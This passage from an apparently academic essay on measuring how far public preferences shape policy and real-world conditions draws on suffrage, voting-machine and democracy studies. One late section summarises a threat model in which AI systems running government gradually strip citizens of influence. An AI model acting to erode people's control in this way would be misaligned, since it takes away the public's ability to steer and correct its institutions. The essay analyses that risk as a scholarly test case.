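Aditya Dasgupta and Devesh Kapur (2020) looked at overload more closely by surveying officials who run rural development programmes across India and asking them to keep diaries of how they spent their time. Officials with fewer resources were worse at carrying out programmes, plausibly because they had too little time for management. Resources were also scarcer where it was less clear which politician was responsible for the programmes. If voters can't tell whom to blame for poor implementation, politicians have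 little reason to fund improvements.

Adam and colleagues credit the accumulated policies with large improvements in public health, social protection and water quality. They don't recommend large-scale deregulation, but want governments to strengthen the administration that carries out the policies. *Balancing Trade-Offs between Policy Responsiveness and Effectiveness* proposes making ministries bear more of the cost of implementing what they draft and giving the agencies below them a say in the design. The idea is plausible, but the short article argues for it without testing it.

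As rules accumulate, their results also become harder to study. When twenty rules apply to a river, the effect of the newest may depend on the other nineteen. A researcher may be able to estimate the effect of the whole set but not of any one rule.

### Policies that officials carry out to little effect

In every case so far except that of the British prosecutors, whose discretion probably helped, something went wrong between the decision and the work of officials. Means–ends decoupling is harder to detect because the agency's records look as they should.

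For example, Miernyk sorted $861 million that the EDA had spent nationally on public works by the end of 1972 according to how closely each project was tied to new business. Only 7 percent went to projects with a direct link, such as a facility that a particular company needed before it would open a plant. Another 14 percent had an indirect link, such as an industrial site that might or might not find a tenant. The other 79 percent paid for amenities, including many water and sewer systems. His classification depended partly on judgement, though he thought any errors would make the links look stronger than they were.

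These projects were lawful and the communities needed them. But Congress had set out to bring jobs to depressed areas, and a sewer in a town with no prospective employers may bring very few. Miernyk attributes this partly to politics. Concentrating the money in places likely to grow would have produced more jobs, but each member of Congress wanted projects in their own district. A study of laws would find a jobs programme, and a study of spending would find money used on eligible projects, but neither would show whether anyone got a job.

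School grants provide a cleaner test because researchers can choose at random which schools receive them. *Inputs, Incentives, and Complementarities in Education* (2019), by Isaac Mbiti, Karthik Muralidharan and colleagues, reports an experiment in 350 Tanzanian schools. Some received a grant to spend as they wished, some offered teachers bonuses for their pupils' results, and some had both. The money reached the schools, so the failure Reinikka and Svensson found in Uganda did not occur. After two years, the grants alone had no effect on test scores, but grants and bonuses together raised them significantly.

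A Ugandan parent in 1995 and a Tanzanian parent whose child's school received only the grant would have seen much the same test results, but for different reasons. The remedy in Uganda was to get the money to the schools, whereas the Tanzanian schools already had the money and needed a different policy. Someone who compared public preferences only with test scores would not know which remedy to recommend.

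### Policy drift

Policy drift can be large even when everyone complies with the law. The US federal minimum wage stayed at $7.25 an hour from July 2009 to July 2025, and inflation cut what it could buy by about a third.

Jacob Hacker, an American political scientist, made policy drift central to his account of the US welfare state in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (2004). Other researchers had observed that the main social programmes survived attacks by conservative governments largely intact. Hacker agreed that the laws had mostly survived, but argued that they protected people less well because their risks had changed. Fewer workers had health insurance through their employers. Companies were replacing pensions that guaranteed an income with savings accounts whose value depended on the markets. Public programmes did not expand to cover these risks.

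Hacker argues that drift, which can look like an accident, often has supporters. A group that wants less social protection may lack the votes to repeal a popular programme but still be able to block every attempt to update it, especially in the United States, where a bill can fail at many stages. Blocking these updates affects people's lives without producing a new law for a researcher to count.

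A measure of enacted policy may or may not detect drift, depending on its design. A study of newly adopted laws will usually miss it, but a comparison of actual and preferred minimum wages, like the one by Simonovits and colleagues, can reveal it, because the wage people consider decent tends to rise with prices. The same method would be harder to apply to Hacker's examples, because a health insurance law contains no single number that falls behind as conditions change.

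Drift can also increase the role of government. Before the United States began adjusting its income tax brackets for inflation in 1985, rising prices pushed people into higher brackets, and their taxes rose without a vote in Congress.

### Three gaps in migration policy

In *The Effectiveness of Immigration Policies* (2013), Mathias Czaika and Hein de Haas distinguish three gaps between what governments promise on immigration and what happens. The discursive gap is between what politicians say they want and the policies they put on paper. The implementation gap is between those policies and what officials do. The efficacy gap arises when officials carry out the policies but migration changes less than intended. The paper argues that critics conflate these gaps when they compare promises to reduce immigration with the number of arrivals, as they often do to show that migration laws don't work.

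The last two closely match Bromley and Powell's distinction between rules that an organization doesn't follow and rules that it follows to little effect. The discursive gap differs because it opens before any official acts. In 2010, for example, Britain's Conservatives promised to bring net migration, the number of people arriving minus the number leaving, below 100,000 a year. In government they tightened the rules for students and workers from outside the European Union, but EU law gave EU citizens a right to move to Britain for work. Net migration stayed above the target throughout the decade. Much of that result is poor evidence of whether the new rules worked, because they could not control all the migration that the promise covered.

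A measure based on enacted policy can capture the discursive gap if it compares opinion with the content of laws rather than with speeches, but it cannot capture the other two gaps. Measuring the number of migrants instead would capture all three, but it would also include the effects of wars and job markets, which often influence migration more than policy does.

In a later study of travel visas (2017), Czaika and de Haas found that visa requirements reduce both arrivals and departures, because people who have got in are reluctant to leave if they might not be able to return. A government that introduces visas in response to public opinion could therefore appear successful if a researcher counts arrivals, but much less successful if the researcher counts migrants living in the country.

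## Can influence be measured on actual conditions?

Because so much can go wrong between a law and its results, a researcher might want to leave laws out and directly compare what people want with how they live. The main obstacle is that nearly everyone wants the same outcome on many of the conditions that matter most.

A researcher can estimate a slope for the minimum wage because people in some states want a higher one than people in others. But almost everyone wants fewer infant deaths. If 98 percent of people in every state do, there are no differences in opinion to compare with the differences in death rates. A survey might find 97 percent in one state and 99 percent in another, but that gap would mostly reflect who happened to answer. The slope would then be unknown, and the public might have a great deal of influence over infant deaths or none.

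People do differ in how much priority they give to a condition. *Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health* (Fujiwara 2015) cites a 2013 survey in which 49 percent of Brazilians named better health care as a priority for the government, including 51 percent of those with low family incomes and 40 percent of those with high ones. But priorities are a poor substitute for preferences in the equation because, as Wlezien suggests, people may give priority to whatever is going badly, which can make the slope negative even if the public has influence.

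### Changing who has power

Since influence also depends on people's power to express their preferences, a researcher can look for a reform that gave one group more power while everyone's preferences stayed the same. Imagine that a state's health budget is an average of what two groups of voters want, weighted by how much power each group has:

health budget = w × (what group 1 wants) + (1 − w) × (what group 2 wants)

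Here w is the first group's share of power, between 0 and 1. Suppose voters with little schooling want 14 percent of state spending to go to health care and everyone else wants 8 percent. If the voters with little schooling have 30 percent of the power, health care gets 9.8 percent of spending. If a reform raises their share to 40 percent, health care gets 10.4 percent, although both groups still want the same spending as before. The researcher can then check whether people's health improved.

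This method works only if the groups disagree. If both had wanted 10 percent, the reform would have changed nothing, even in a state that always did what its voters asked. So the method can show what a group gains from more power relative to others, but not how much influence the public has when everyone wants the same policy. The reform's timing must also be unrelated to anything else that affects the condition.

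### Votes for American women

In American cities in 1900, one child in five died before age five. Scientists had recently learned that germs cause many diseases, and that families could prevent some of them by boiling milk and washing their hands. *Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History* (Miller, 2008) investigates whether giving women the vote helped children benefit from these discoveries. Miller had reason to expect it would, because women seem to give children's welfare more weight in their choices than men do.

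States and territories began giving women the vote in 1869. Twenty-nine of the 48 states had given women at least some voting rights before the Nineteenth Amendment extended the vote to women across the whole country in 1920. Miller used the states' different dates to see what changed in each state after its law took effect.

Legislators changed their behaviour immediately. Health spending then rose by 36 percent within a year and 81 percent within five, according to Fujiwara's summary of the results. This money paid for large campaigns in which health workers taught hygiene door to door. Child mortality fell by 8 to 15 percent, or about 20,000 fewer deaths a year nationwide.

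*Women's Preferences and Child Survival in American History* (Miller, 2006), an earlier draft of the study, describes how Congress also passed the Sheppard–Towner Act in 1921, which gave the federal Children's Bureau more than a million dollars a year. Over the next seven years, the bureau's programme visited more than three million homes and set up almost 3,000 prenatal centres. Miller quotes a historian who thought members of Congress mainly feared that women would punish them at the polls. Nobody yet knew how women would vote, so women may have had influence before they had voted much.

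Several findings suggest that women's suffrage itself reduced child deaths, rather than that the states adopting it were already doing more for children. The alternative is plausible because women's organizations campaigned for both causes. However, the trend in child mortality did not change just before the laws, and the characteristics of states in 1900 did not predict when they would adopt them. The effects were also similar in states that accepted women's suffrage only because the Nineteenth Amendment required it. Deaths fell only from childhood infections that better hygiene helps prevent, such as diarrhoeal disease, whereas rising incomes would probably have reduced deaths from other causes too.

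The effect probably depended on the state of medical knowledge. If women had won the vote in 1850, politicians might have listened to them just as closely but saved far fewer children, because nobody knew that boiling milk kills germs. In the notation used earlier, B would have been the same and d much smaller.

Morgan-Collins (2018) notes that some of the early gains in public spending were later reversed, and Congress let the Sheppard–Towner Act lapse in 1929. A common explanation is that politicians stopped worrying about women voters once it was clear that women did not vote as a bloc. If so, a study of the years just after a reform could overstate the reform's lasting effect on influence.

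### Voting machines in Brazil

Until the mid-1990s, Brazilians voted on paper. To vote for a state legislator, they had to write down a name or a five-digit number, and in 1998 a voter in the state of São Paulo had 1,265 candidates to choose from. Almost a quarter of Brazilian adults could not read or write a simple note. About a quarter of paper votes for state legislatures did not count because they were blank or did not match any candidate.

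Electronic machines made voting easier. Voters typed a number on a keypad like a telephone's, saw the candidate's photograph and confirmed their choice. If no candidate had that number, the machine showed an error message. The government had mainly wanted to count votes faster, and the machine's head designer called the fall in uncounted votes "a surprise".

Brazil did not have enough voting machines for the whole country in 1998, so the authorities sent them to municipalities with more than 40,500 registered voters. Fujiwara compared municipalities just above this cutoff with those just below it. The two groups had similar incomes, schooling and turnout, but the share of votes that counted was about 12 percentage points higher where people used the machines. The difference was about 15 points in municipalities with high illiteracy and 9 points in the rest. There was no jump at the cutoff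 in 1994, when everyone voted on paper, or in 2002, when everyone used machines. In effect, the machines gave the vote to many people with little schooling, who depend on public health care more than richer Brazilians do.

This comparison couldn't show what happened to state health spending, because municipalities on both sides of the cutoff elected the same state governments. Fujiwara therefore compared Brazil's 27 states across the three elections. Suppose 80 percent of voters in one state live in municipalities above the cutoff, but only 30 percent in another. The machines reach those voters in 1998, and in 2002 they reach the remaining 20 percent in the first state and 70 percent in the second. If the machines affect health care, the first state should pull ahead after 1998 and the second should catch up after 2002, a pattern few other causes would produce.

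Fujiwara found the pattern in votes, health spending and births. The table shows his estimates of the effects of moving a whole state from paper ballots to voting machines. The figures for births cover mothers who had not finished primary school.

| What Fujiwara measured | Average | Effect of the machines |
|---|---|---|
| Share of votes that counted | 83% | +10 percentage points |
| Health care's share of state spending | 9.9% | +3.4 points |
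| Mothers with at least seven prenatal visits | 36% | +7 points |
| Babies with a low birth weight (under 2.5 kg) | 7.7% | −0.5 points |

The effects probably built up over about eight years. Mothers who had finished primary school are a useful check because the machines were less likely to have given them a vote. Their prenatal visits and their babies' weights showed no clear change. If demand for health care had been rising in those states for some other reason, municipal health spending would probably have followed the same pattern, but it did not.

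The evidence gets weaker further along the chain. The effect on health care's share of spending is very unlikely to be due to chance. The effect on prenatal visits could be in Fujiwara's simplest analysis, though it becomes more certain once he accounts for the states' population, income, poverty and inequality. Fujiwara also warns against dividing the effect on birth weights by the effect on health spending to work out how much each extra point of spending helped. The machines may have changed other policies that affect newborns, so a measure of pass-through calculated this way could be wrong.

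Fujiwara's spending figures record what states actually spent, so they measure an implemented output. They do not show which decisions produced the change in spending. Legislatures may have moved to the left, but that estimate is too imprecise to be much use. States did not clearly spend more in total, and the only category that clearly shrank was "administration and planning". That decrease may have meant less waste or fewer useful projects, so some people may have lost something Fujiwara could not measure.

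A later study, *Free or fair elections?*, found that the machines also made it harder to add false votes to the tally sheets after voting had ended, although they made it more attractive to vote illegally more than once. Politicians may therefore have responded partly because it was harder to invent votes during the count. In that case voters would still have gained power, but the gain would not have been limited to people with little schooling.

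Power can also shift when different people hold office. *Increases In Women's Political Representation Associated With Reductions In Child Mortality* (Hessel, González Jaramillo and colleagues, 2020) studied 3,167 Brazilian municipalities from 2000 to 2015. The election of a female mayor was associated with a decline in deaths among children under five, as was a rise to 20 percent or more in women's share of seats in state legislatures and the federal Chamber of Deputies. This is weaker evidence than Fujiwara's because no cutoff determined which places elected women. Changing attitudes in a town might have led both voters to elect a woman and parents to take better care of their children.

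### More spending without fewer deaths

If giving one group the vote can save children, child deaths might fall faster when a whole country becomes democratic. *Democracy, Dictatorship, and Infant Mortality Revisited* (2003) reported that democracies had lower infant mortality than dictatorships at every level of development. Ross (2006), in *Is Democracy Good for the Poor?*, disputed findings of this kind. He found that in 44 countries that became democracies between 1970 and 1999, infant mortality fell by 10.7 percent in the five years before the change and by 7.4 percent in the five years after.

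Ross argued that earlier studies had left out many of the most successful dictatorships. He suggested that democracies publish statistics because their citizens demand them, while poor dictatorships do so because lenders such as the International Monetary Fund require them. Richer dictatorships, such as Saudi Arabia and Libya, could avoid both pressures and were often missing from the data. One prominent study had used only about a third of the observations that complete data would have provided. Child survival improved in some of these countries even though parents could not vote the government out. From 1970 to 2000, child mortality fell by 47 percent in the dictatorships with the least data and by 39 percent in the others.

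Ross compiled data on 168 countries and filled in the missing 18 percent with statistical estimates. He also accounted for lasting differences between countries and for the worldwide fall in child deaths, which owed much to cheap measures such as vaccines. Ignoring this fall could make democracy, which was spreading in the same years, appear to have caused it. In 15 tests using different methods and sources of mortality data, democracy had a clear effect only once, which is about what chance would produce. Even then, a complete move from dictatorship to democracy reduced child mortality by only 0.2 deaths per thousand a year, a tenth of the average worldwide decline.

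This result is surprising because other researchers had found good evidence that democracies spend more on health and education. Ross argues that the extra money mostly goes to people who are not poor. Middle-class parents will pay for a doctor if their child falls ill. When the government pays instead, the family saves money, but the child would probably have survived anyway. Public spending prevents a death only if the family could not otherwise have afforded the treatment.

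Household surveys gave this explanation some support. In 38 of 42 developing countries, children in the richest fifth of households were more likely than those in the poorest fifth to get treatment for diarrhoea at a public facility. The poor did not receive a larger share of this treatment in democracies than in dictatorships. But the surveys measured only who used public services, and Ross did not trace which families benefited from the extra money that democracies spend.

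His explanation is compatible with Fujiwara's results. A new democracy may mainly give power to people with middling incomes, who can already pay for some health care. The Brazilian machines gave power mostly to people with little schooling, and it was their babies whose health improved. The effect on a condition therefore depends both on who gains power and on how closely the government listens to them.

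Ross's data also can't rule out an effect large enough to save many children, even though he found no clear one. In his analysis of UNICEF's child mortality figures, which accounts for lasting differences between countries and for global trends, the margin of error for a complete move to democracy runs from a reduction of about 13 percent to an increase of about 10 percent. Miller estimated that women's suffrage reduced child mortality by 8 to 15 percent, and most of that range falls within Ross's margin of error.

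Later researchers have avoided some of the gaps in national statistics by using surveys of mothers. Kudamatsu (2007), in *Has Democratization Reduced Infant Mortality in Sub-Saharan Africa?*, used surveys from 28 African countries to compare children born to the same mother before and after democratization. He found that infants born after democratization were more likely to survive. Because he compared siblings, lasting differences between families could not explain the result. Using surveys also meant he did not have to rely on what governments chose to publish.

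*Democracy Reduces Inequality* (Ho, Mabeu and Pongou, 2026) also compared children within families in Africa, using data from 1960 to 2016. It found that democratization narrowed gaps in infant health and that the most vulnerable infants apparently benefited most. At least for Africa, this is strong evidence against Ross's view that the benefits of democracy bypass the poor.

*Where has democracy helped the poor* (2024) lists studies on both sides of the dispute and criticizes most of the earlier ones for estimating only an average effect across all countries. An average near zero could mean that democracy makes no difference anywhere, or that it saved many children in some countries while other countries did worse after becoming democratic.

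### Responsive states and better conditions

A different approach is to check whether conditions are better where governments respond more to the public. Patrick Flavin did this for the American states in *Is There a Tradeoff Between Policy Responsiveness and Government Effectiveness?* (2022). For each state and year, he compared how liberal the residents were with how liberal the policies were, then drew a line through the data. The closer a state was to the line, the more responsive he considered it.

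Flavin then looked at 28 conditions, including unemployment, violent crime, high school graduation and carbon dioxide emissions. More responsive states did better on some and worse on others, with no consistent pattern. He was testing an old worry that governments govern badly if they listen too closely to the public, and his results are evidence against it.

The public can influence these conditions even if their average level is the same in responsive and unresponsive states. Suppose a liberal state adopts the strict emissions limits its residents want, and a conservative state adopts the loose limits its residents want. Both states are responsive, but emissions fall in the first and rise in the second. These changes might cancel out, leaving responsive states with the same average emissions as unresponsive ones.

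Distance from the line is also an imperfect measure of responsiveness. It corresponds to the error in Wlezien's equation, which is the difference between a state's policy and the usual policy for a public with those views. If states usually make policy more conservative than their residents want, a state that gives its residents exactly what they want will be off the line and look unresponsive. To study influence on a condition such as emissions, a researcher would have to compare that condition with what each state's residents wanted, or find a reform that changed who had power in a state.

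### How much of a condition governments control

Even if preferences vary, conditions are harder to study when governments have less control over them. Wlezien's contrast between abortion access and economic growth illustrates this. A law that makes clinics close changes access almost immediately, although residents of an American state that bans abortion can travel to another state. Years after a law meant to increase growth passes, economists may still disagree about its effect.

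Child mortality is somewhere between the two. It declined almost everywhere from 1970 to 2000, in both democracies and dictatorships. In a draft paper, Miller attributed nearly 10 percent of the US decline from 1900 to 1930 to women's suffrage. That is a large effect for one reform, but a researcher still has to separate it from the causes of the rest of the decline.

Conditions can also take a long time to change. Fujiwara's method depended on changes that closely followed elections, and he studied newborns partly because their health can improve soon after health care does. He couldn't have used the method to study lung cancer, which often appears decades after people start smoking. Today's cancer rates partly reflect the tobacco laws of the 1990s, so comparing them with current opinion would leave out some of the people who shaped those laws and have since died. Comparing them with opinion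 from that time would help, but the longer delay also leaves more time for other causes to affect cancer rates.

It may also be unclear which government is responsible for a condition. In Brazil, the states paid for almost 30 percent of public health care, municipalities for 20 percent, and the federal government for the rest. A pregnant woman who waits months for an appointment can't easily tell which of them is to blame. Outside causes and long delays make influence harder to detect, but unclear responsibility can also reduce influence itself. As Wlezien points out, politicians have less reason to act if voters are unlikely to give them credit or blame.

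In some areas, such as national security and much of regulation, people have trouble seeing the results of policy. But pollution is often easier to see than the laws that control it, and Wlezien suggests that people may judge what the government is doing by the condition. Someone who has never heard of a particular emissions law may still vote against a government because the air is dirty. Politicians who expect this have a reason to clean the air even if polls show no demand for any particular law, and a study that compared opinion only with laws could miss that influence.

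## Do good conditions show that people have influence?

Miller and Fujiwara could show how people's power affected health only because an unusual reform had shifted that power. It would be easier to infer people's influence from how well they live. Nearly everyone wants to be healthy, safe and out of poverty, so a group that is all three might seem to have had the power to bring that about.

The American sociologist G. William Domhoff makes a version of this inference in *Basics of Studying Power*. He looks for powerful groups mainly by asking who governs, who wins and who benefits. A group governs if it holds many of the important positions, wins if it gets its way when groups disagree over policy, and benefits if it has a large share of the things people value. Domhoff reasons that if everyone wants as much of these things as possible, the groups that have the most are probably powerful.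 He suggests that differences between groups in death rates, including infant death rates, may be the most sensitive sign of power, because no one wants their children to die.

Domhoff cites some evidence for the link from a study of 18 Western democracies, in which countries with strong trade unions and successful social democratic parties had more equal incomes and spent more on welfare. But his argument concerns how large a share each group has, not how well people live overall. If infant deaths fell by half in every social class, people would be much better off, but he could not infer from this which class had power.

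In *Community Power and Political Theory*, the political scientist Nelson Polsby argued that even if we know who benefits from the way things are, we don't know that they brought it about, that they do anything to maintain it, or that they could prevent it from changing. Miller's study of women's suffrage illustrates the problem. The reform saved thousands of children a year through their mothers' influence, though the children couldn't vote and had no influence of their own.

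Polsby was one of the pluralists, political scientists who preferred to trace who had influenced particular decisions. Domhoff recounts the best-known example, Robert Dahl's study of New Haven, Connecticut, in the late 1950s. He replies that this method has weaknesses too, since parts of a decision can stay hidden and the people involved may exaggerate their roles or forget what happened. But he accepts that a group may benefit by accident or because powerful people choose to pass some benefits down.

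Domhoff's solution in *Power at the National Level* is to use three indicators together and treat the case for a group's power as convincing only if all of them point to that group. This approach is sensible for a study of elites. The US upper class, by his estimate at most 1 percent of the population, owns 35 to 40 percent of private wealth, and he then checks whether its members also run corporations and shape policy. The approach is less helpful for the public as a whole, because most people never hold an important position, however much influence they have as voters.

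### Power and luck

The political theorist Brian Barry explained more exactly how people can get what they want without power. According to *Power and Luck*, he defined *luck* as the probability of getting what you want without trying, and *decisiveness* as the amount by which trying raises that probability.

Suppose the residents of two towns want a clean river. The first town has no factories upstream, so its river has a 90 percent chance of being clean whatever the residents do. In the second, the chance is 20 percent if the residents do nothing and 70 percent if they campaign. The first town has luck of 0.9 and decisiveness of zero, while the second has luck of 0.2 and decisiveness of 0.5. The river is more likely to be clean in the first town, but only the second town's residents can affect whether theirs is clean.

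Being decisive in one dispute isn't enough to make someone powerful, because it may depend on who happens to agree with them. For Barry, people are more powerful the more opposition they could overcome. Having powerful friends with similar interests makes them luckier but not more powerful. If Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, Mexico will get what it wants more often, but this doesn't make it more powerful than Costa Rica.

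Keith Dowding, another political theorist, added the idea of *systematic luck*, which people have when the structure of society regularly gives them what they want without their having to act. His main example is owners of capital. Governments want economic growth before the next election, so they tend to avoid policies that would hurt business, even if no business asks them to. Dowding suggests that we can tell luck from power when someone challenges a group's interests, because a group that is only lucky will be unable to respond.

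Other theorists think this understates the power of business. Barry (2003), in *Capitalists Rule. OK?*, argued that capitalists collectively have power over governments, and that people can deny this only by limiting the concept of power arbitrarily. *Power and Luck*, by Steven Lukes and LaDawn Haglund, adds that the position of business is not inevitable. Scandinavian countries with a social democratic history distribute income differently from other capitalist countries, so political choices must affect how much power owners have.

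However, Lukes and Haglund accept Dowding's claim that we cannot attribute power to elites simply because they benefit, and this is the point that matters for measurement. The same reasoning must apply to everyone else who benefits.

### A city that made no decision

Someone can also have power over a condition when there is no decision for researchers to study. In *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), the political scientist Matthew Crenson compared Gary and East Chicago, two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana with similarly dirty air. East Chicago passed a law to control air pollution in 1949, but Gary did not until 1962.

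One company, U.S. Steel, dominated Gary, while East Chicago had several steel companies. Crenson found little sign that U.S. Steel had fought against pollution control. He concluded that it hadn't needed to, because people in Gary expected it to object and for years hardly raised the subject. A pluralist studying decisions on air pollution in Gary in the 1950s would have found almost none, and Crenson took that absence as evidence of U.S. Steel's power. He also compared about fifty American cities and found that pollution was less likely to become a political issue where industry had a reputation for power.

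The argument depends on the comparison with East Chicago. There are countless decisions that governments never make, and most of these omissions don't show that anyone has power. Lukes and Haglund argue that inaction can be an exercise of power, but only if a baseline shows what the actor could feasibly have done. East Chicago provided a baseline for Gary because it showed that a steel city could pass such a law.

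Crenson's evidence can still be read another way. People in Gary may have worried that they would lose their jobs if the city controlled pollution, and may have preferred dirty air to that risk. If so, the city's inaction matched what they wanted. To decide between the two readings, a researcher would need to know what Gary would have done if its residents had cared more about the air.

### Asking what would have happened

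Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, gives a general test for this kind of question. People have power over a condition only if it would have been different had they wanted something different. In his example, a water system will work for a woman's whole life without maintenance. She wants clean water and always gets it, but the pipes would deliver water even if she wanted something else. She therefore benefits systematically without having any power over what she gets.

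People can pass this test without doing anything. Abizadeh imagines the owner of a giant corporation who would move it abroad if taxes rose. The government knows this and keeps taxes low, so he never has to make a threat. If the corporation began to need educated workers and he wanted higher taxes to pay for schools, the government would raise taxes. U.S. Steel probably had this kind of power in Gary. Voters can have it too, as when members of Congress funded health care for mothers and infants because they feared how women would vote.

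A harder case is the owner of a small business who can't move. He also gets the taxes he wants, but only because hundreds of mobile owners want the same. Abizadeh says the small owner has power, since taxes would change if owners like him wanted something different. But if he alone changed his mind, taxes would stay the same. It seems better to say that the mobile owners have influence as a group and that he is lucky to agree with them. A single voter is in a similar position, so researchers studying public influence have to ask what would happen if many people's preferences changed.

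Decisions can be responsive or unresponsive, and conditions can be good or bad. In all four combinations, the condition leaves open whether people had influence over it:

| Decisions | Conditions | Example | What else could be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsive | Good | US states that gave women the vote, where health spending rose and fewer children died | Deaths might have fallen just as fast without the reform |
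| Responsive | Bad | A parliament that passes every river law the public asks for but hires no inspectors | The rivers might be even dirtier without the laws |
| Unresponsive | Good | Dictatorships where child deaths fell sharply after 1970 | Rulers might have acted because they feared angry parents |
| Unresponsive | Bad | Gary before 1962 | Residents might have preferred jobs to clean air |

Of these examples, the American states are the only case where a researcher has come close to running the test. States gave women the vote at different times, so Miller could estimate how many more children would have died if women had not gained the vote.

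For the rivers, the test is whether they would be dirtier if the public had not demanded the laws. If they would be just as dirty, the public has influence over the laws but not over the condition of the rivers. If they would be much dirtier, the public does have influence over their condition, even though they are still polluted.

Nearly every parent in the dictatorships wanted their children to live, so the test has to be whether more children would have died if parents had been less able to cause trouble for the government. Vaccines reached many countries whether or not their citizens demanded them, which suggests that parents there were at least partly lucky. But an autocrat who builds clinics to prevent unrest is responding to the public, even without elections.

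### Presidents who broke their promises

A government can also ignore what voters say about policy to give them results they want. In *Mandates and Democracy* (2001), Susan Stokes studied this among Latin American presidents who campaigned against free-market reforms and then introduced them in office. In Peru in 1990, Alberto Fujimori campaigned against the drastic anti-inflation measures proposed by his opponent, Mario Vargas Llosa. Fujimori won, and he imposed such measures less than two weeks after taking office. In Argentina in 1989, Carlos Menem promised large wage increases, then turned to cutting spending and selling state companies.

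Stokes concluded that some of these presidents were not only serving themselves. They expected the reforms to make voters better off, but thought voters would not believe this before the election and would choose someone else.

If representing people means acting in their interests, Fujimori and Menem can claim to have done so. Inflation in Peru fell from more than 7,000 percent in 1990 to about 11 percent in 1995, the year voters re-elected both presidents. A president who had kept his promises while prices continued to soar would have been more responsive, but it is very unlikely that voters would have been grateful.

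One objection is that Peruvians had a chance to vote for the shock and chose the candidate who opposed it. If presidents may overrule voters whenever they expect good results, voters learn little from a campaign about what they are choosing. They can only approve or punish the government afterwards, without knowing what the promised policies would have achieved. Voters' approval in 1995 was also less clear than the re-elections of Fujimori and Menem suggest, because Fujimori had shut down Congress in 1992 and about 18 percent of Argentina's workforce was unemployed when Menem won again.

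Both answers concern whether the presidents represented the public, not whether the public had influence. If influence is measured on decisions, voters had little, since they chose one policy and got the other. If it is measured on conditions, the answer depends on why the presidents acted. If Fujimori attacked inflation because Peruvians hated it, and would have put jobs first had they cared more about jobs, then they had influence. If he would have done the same whatever they wanted, perhaps because foreign lenders insisted on it, then Peruvians were lucky in Barry's sense. Inflation could have fallen in either case, so its fall alone doesn't show that they had influence.

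### Good services in a state that citizens cannot steer

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a future in which some conditions could improve while citizens lost influence. As AI systems took over the work of government, crime and petty corruption might fall, and public services might become more efficient. Elections would continue, but politicians would increasingly rely on AI systems to advise them on which laws to pass, draft those laws and even tell them what the law is. Citizens would struggle to understand or criticize decisions, and a state that no longer depended on their work and taxes would have less reason to listen to them. Protest would achieve little if the police could predict and prevent it.

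Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative disempowerment*, in contrast to *absolute disempowerment*, in which people struggle to meet even basic needs. Relative disempowerment could also happen in the economy, where people might stay rich while more and more activity served purposes unrelated to them. Kulveit and colleagues warn that prosperity could hide the change.

This prediction may turn out to be wrong, but a scenario only has to be possible to serve as a test of a measure. Anyone who judged influence by health, safety or income would conclude that these citizens had more influence than ever. The same problem affects *alignment*, a term that Kulveit and colleagues use throughout and define as the degree to which a social system satisfies what people want. Alignment in this sense is congruence, which could stay high for years after people had lost the ability to change anything.

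*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by defining control as the ability to set attainable goals that are "not a foregone conclusion" and to achieve them reliably. Citizens who would get safe streets no matter what they wanted do not have control in this sense, because the safe streets are a foregone conclusion.

AI systems might be able to give people influence without elections by working out what they want and adjusting services to match. If conditions really did change with people's wishes, the public would pass Abizadeh's test, but its influence could be precarious. Abizadeh gives the example of a bedridden mafia boss whose men still carry out his wishes from habit, although he can no longer punish them if they stop. The public could likewise have influence over its services but no means of making sure that it continued.

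Influence can therefore be measured by how much welfare responds to people's preferences, but not by the level of welfare. Suppose a city sends care workers to visit old people at home. In 2030, when residents want ten more visits a year for each old person, they get six more, a slope of 0.6. By 2040 an automated service makes twice as many visits, but the number no longer depends on what residents want. A measure of welfare would show that care had doubled, while the slope would have fallen to zero. If residents then came to prefer fewer visits and more support for relatives who provide care, the number of visits would stay the same.

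## How much does the choice change the result?

The slope of 0.6 for care visits could have come about in two steps. Suppose that when residents wanted ten more visits a year for each old person, the council ordered 7.5 more, and the care service made 80 percent of those. The slope for decisions would be 0.75, and the slope for conditions would be 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. Here the two measures are close, but they can easily differ by much more.

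### Multiplying the links

If every step is a straight line, then:

effect of preferences on conditions = B × p + r

As before, B is the responsiveness of decisions. The pass-through, p, equals d in the earlier equations when decisions and conditions have the same units. The new term, r, is the effect of preferences on conditions other than through the decision, as when residents who want more care for old people visit their neighbours more often.

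Suppose r is zero and the care service loses so many staff that p falls from 0.8 to 0.2. The council still orders 7.5 visits for every ten that residents want, so a measure taken on decisions stays at 0.75. The measure taken on conditions falls from 0.6 to 0.15, a drop of 75 percent. The drop is smaller when there is also a direct route. With r at 0.1, the total falls from 0.7 to 0.25, or by 64 percent.

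The more links a change has to pass through, the less of it remains at the end. If each of four links passes on 80 percent of the change, 41 percent is left. The same multiplication made it hard to get all 70 agreements in Oakland. Miller's study of women's suffrage and Fujiwara's study of voting machines estimate such chains, which run from a group's power through public spending to health.

A researcher has to multiply B by p separately for each place. If one city has a B of 0.9 and a p of 0.2, and another has a B of 0.3 and a p of 0.8, residents of the first have three times as much influence over decisions but less influence over conditions (0.18 compared with 0.24). Multiplying the average B by the average p would give 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, which is higher than the true figure for either city. If Adam and colleagues are right about overloaded administrations, a high B may often occur with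 a low p, because the governments that agree to the most demands will have the fewest staff for each law.

### How many cases a study needs

A slope describes how far a condition moves. A researcher's ability to detect that movement among everything else that affects the condition depends on the correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is zero when two things have no straight-line relationship. If preferences affect conditions only through decisions, and there are no common causes, correlations multiply just as slopes do. For example, if the correlation is 0.5 between preferences and decisions and 0.2 between decisions and conditions, it is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 between preferences and conditions.

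In simple linear models, squaring these figures gives the share of the variation in an effect that a cause produces (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2013, *Quantifying causal influences*). In this example, preferences produce 25 percent of the variation in decisions and 1 percent of the variation in conditions.

A standard approximation gives the number of cases a study needs:

cases needed = 3 + (2.802 ÷ z)², where z = ½ × ln((1 + c) ÷ (1 − c))

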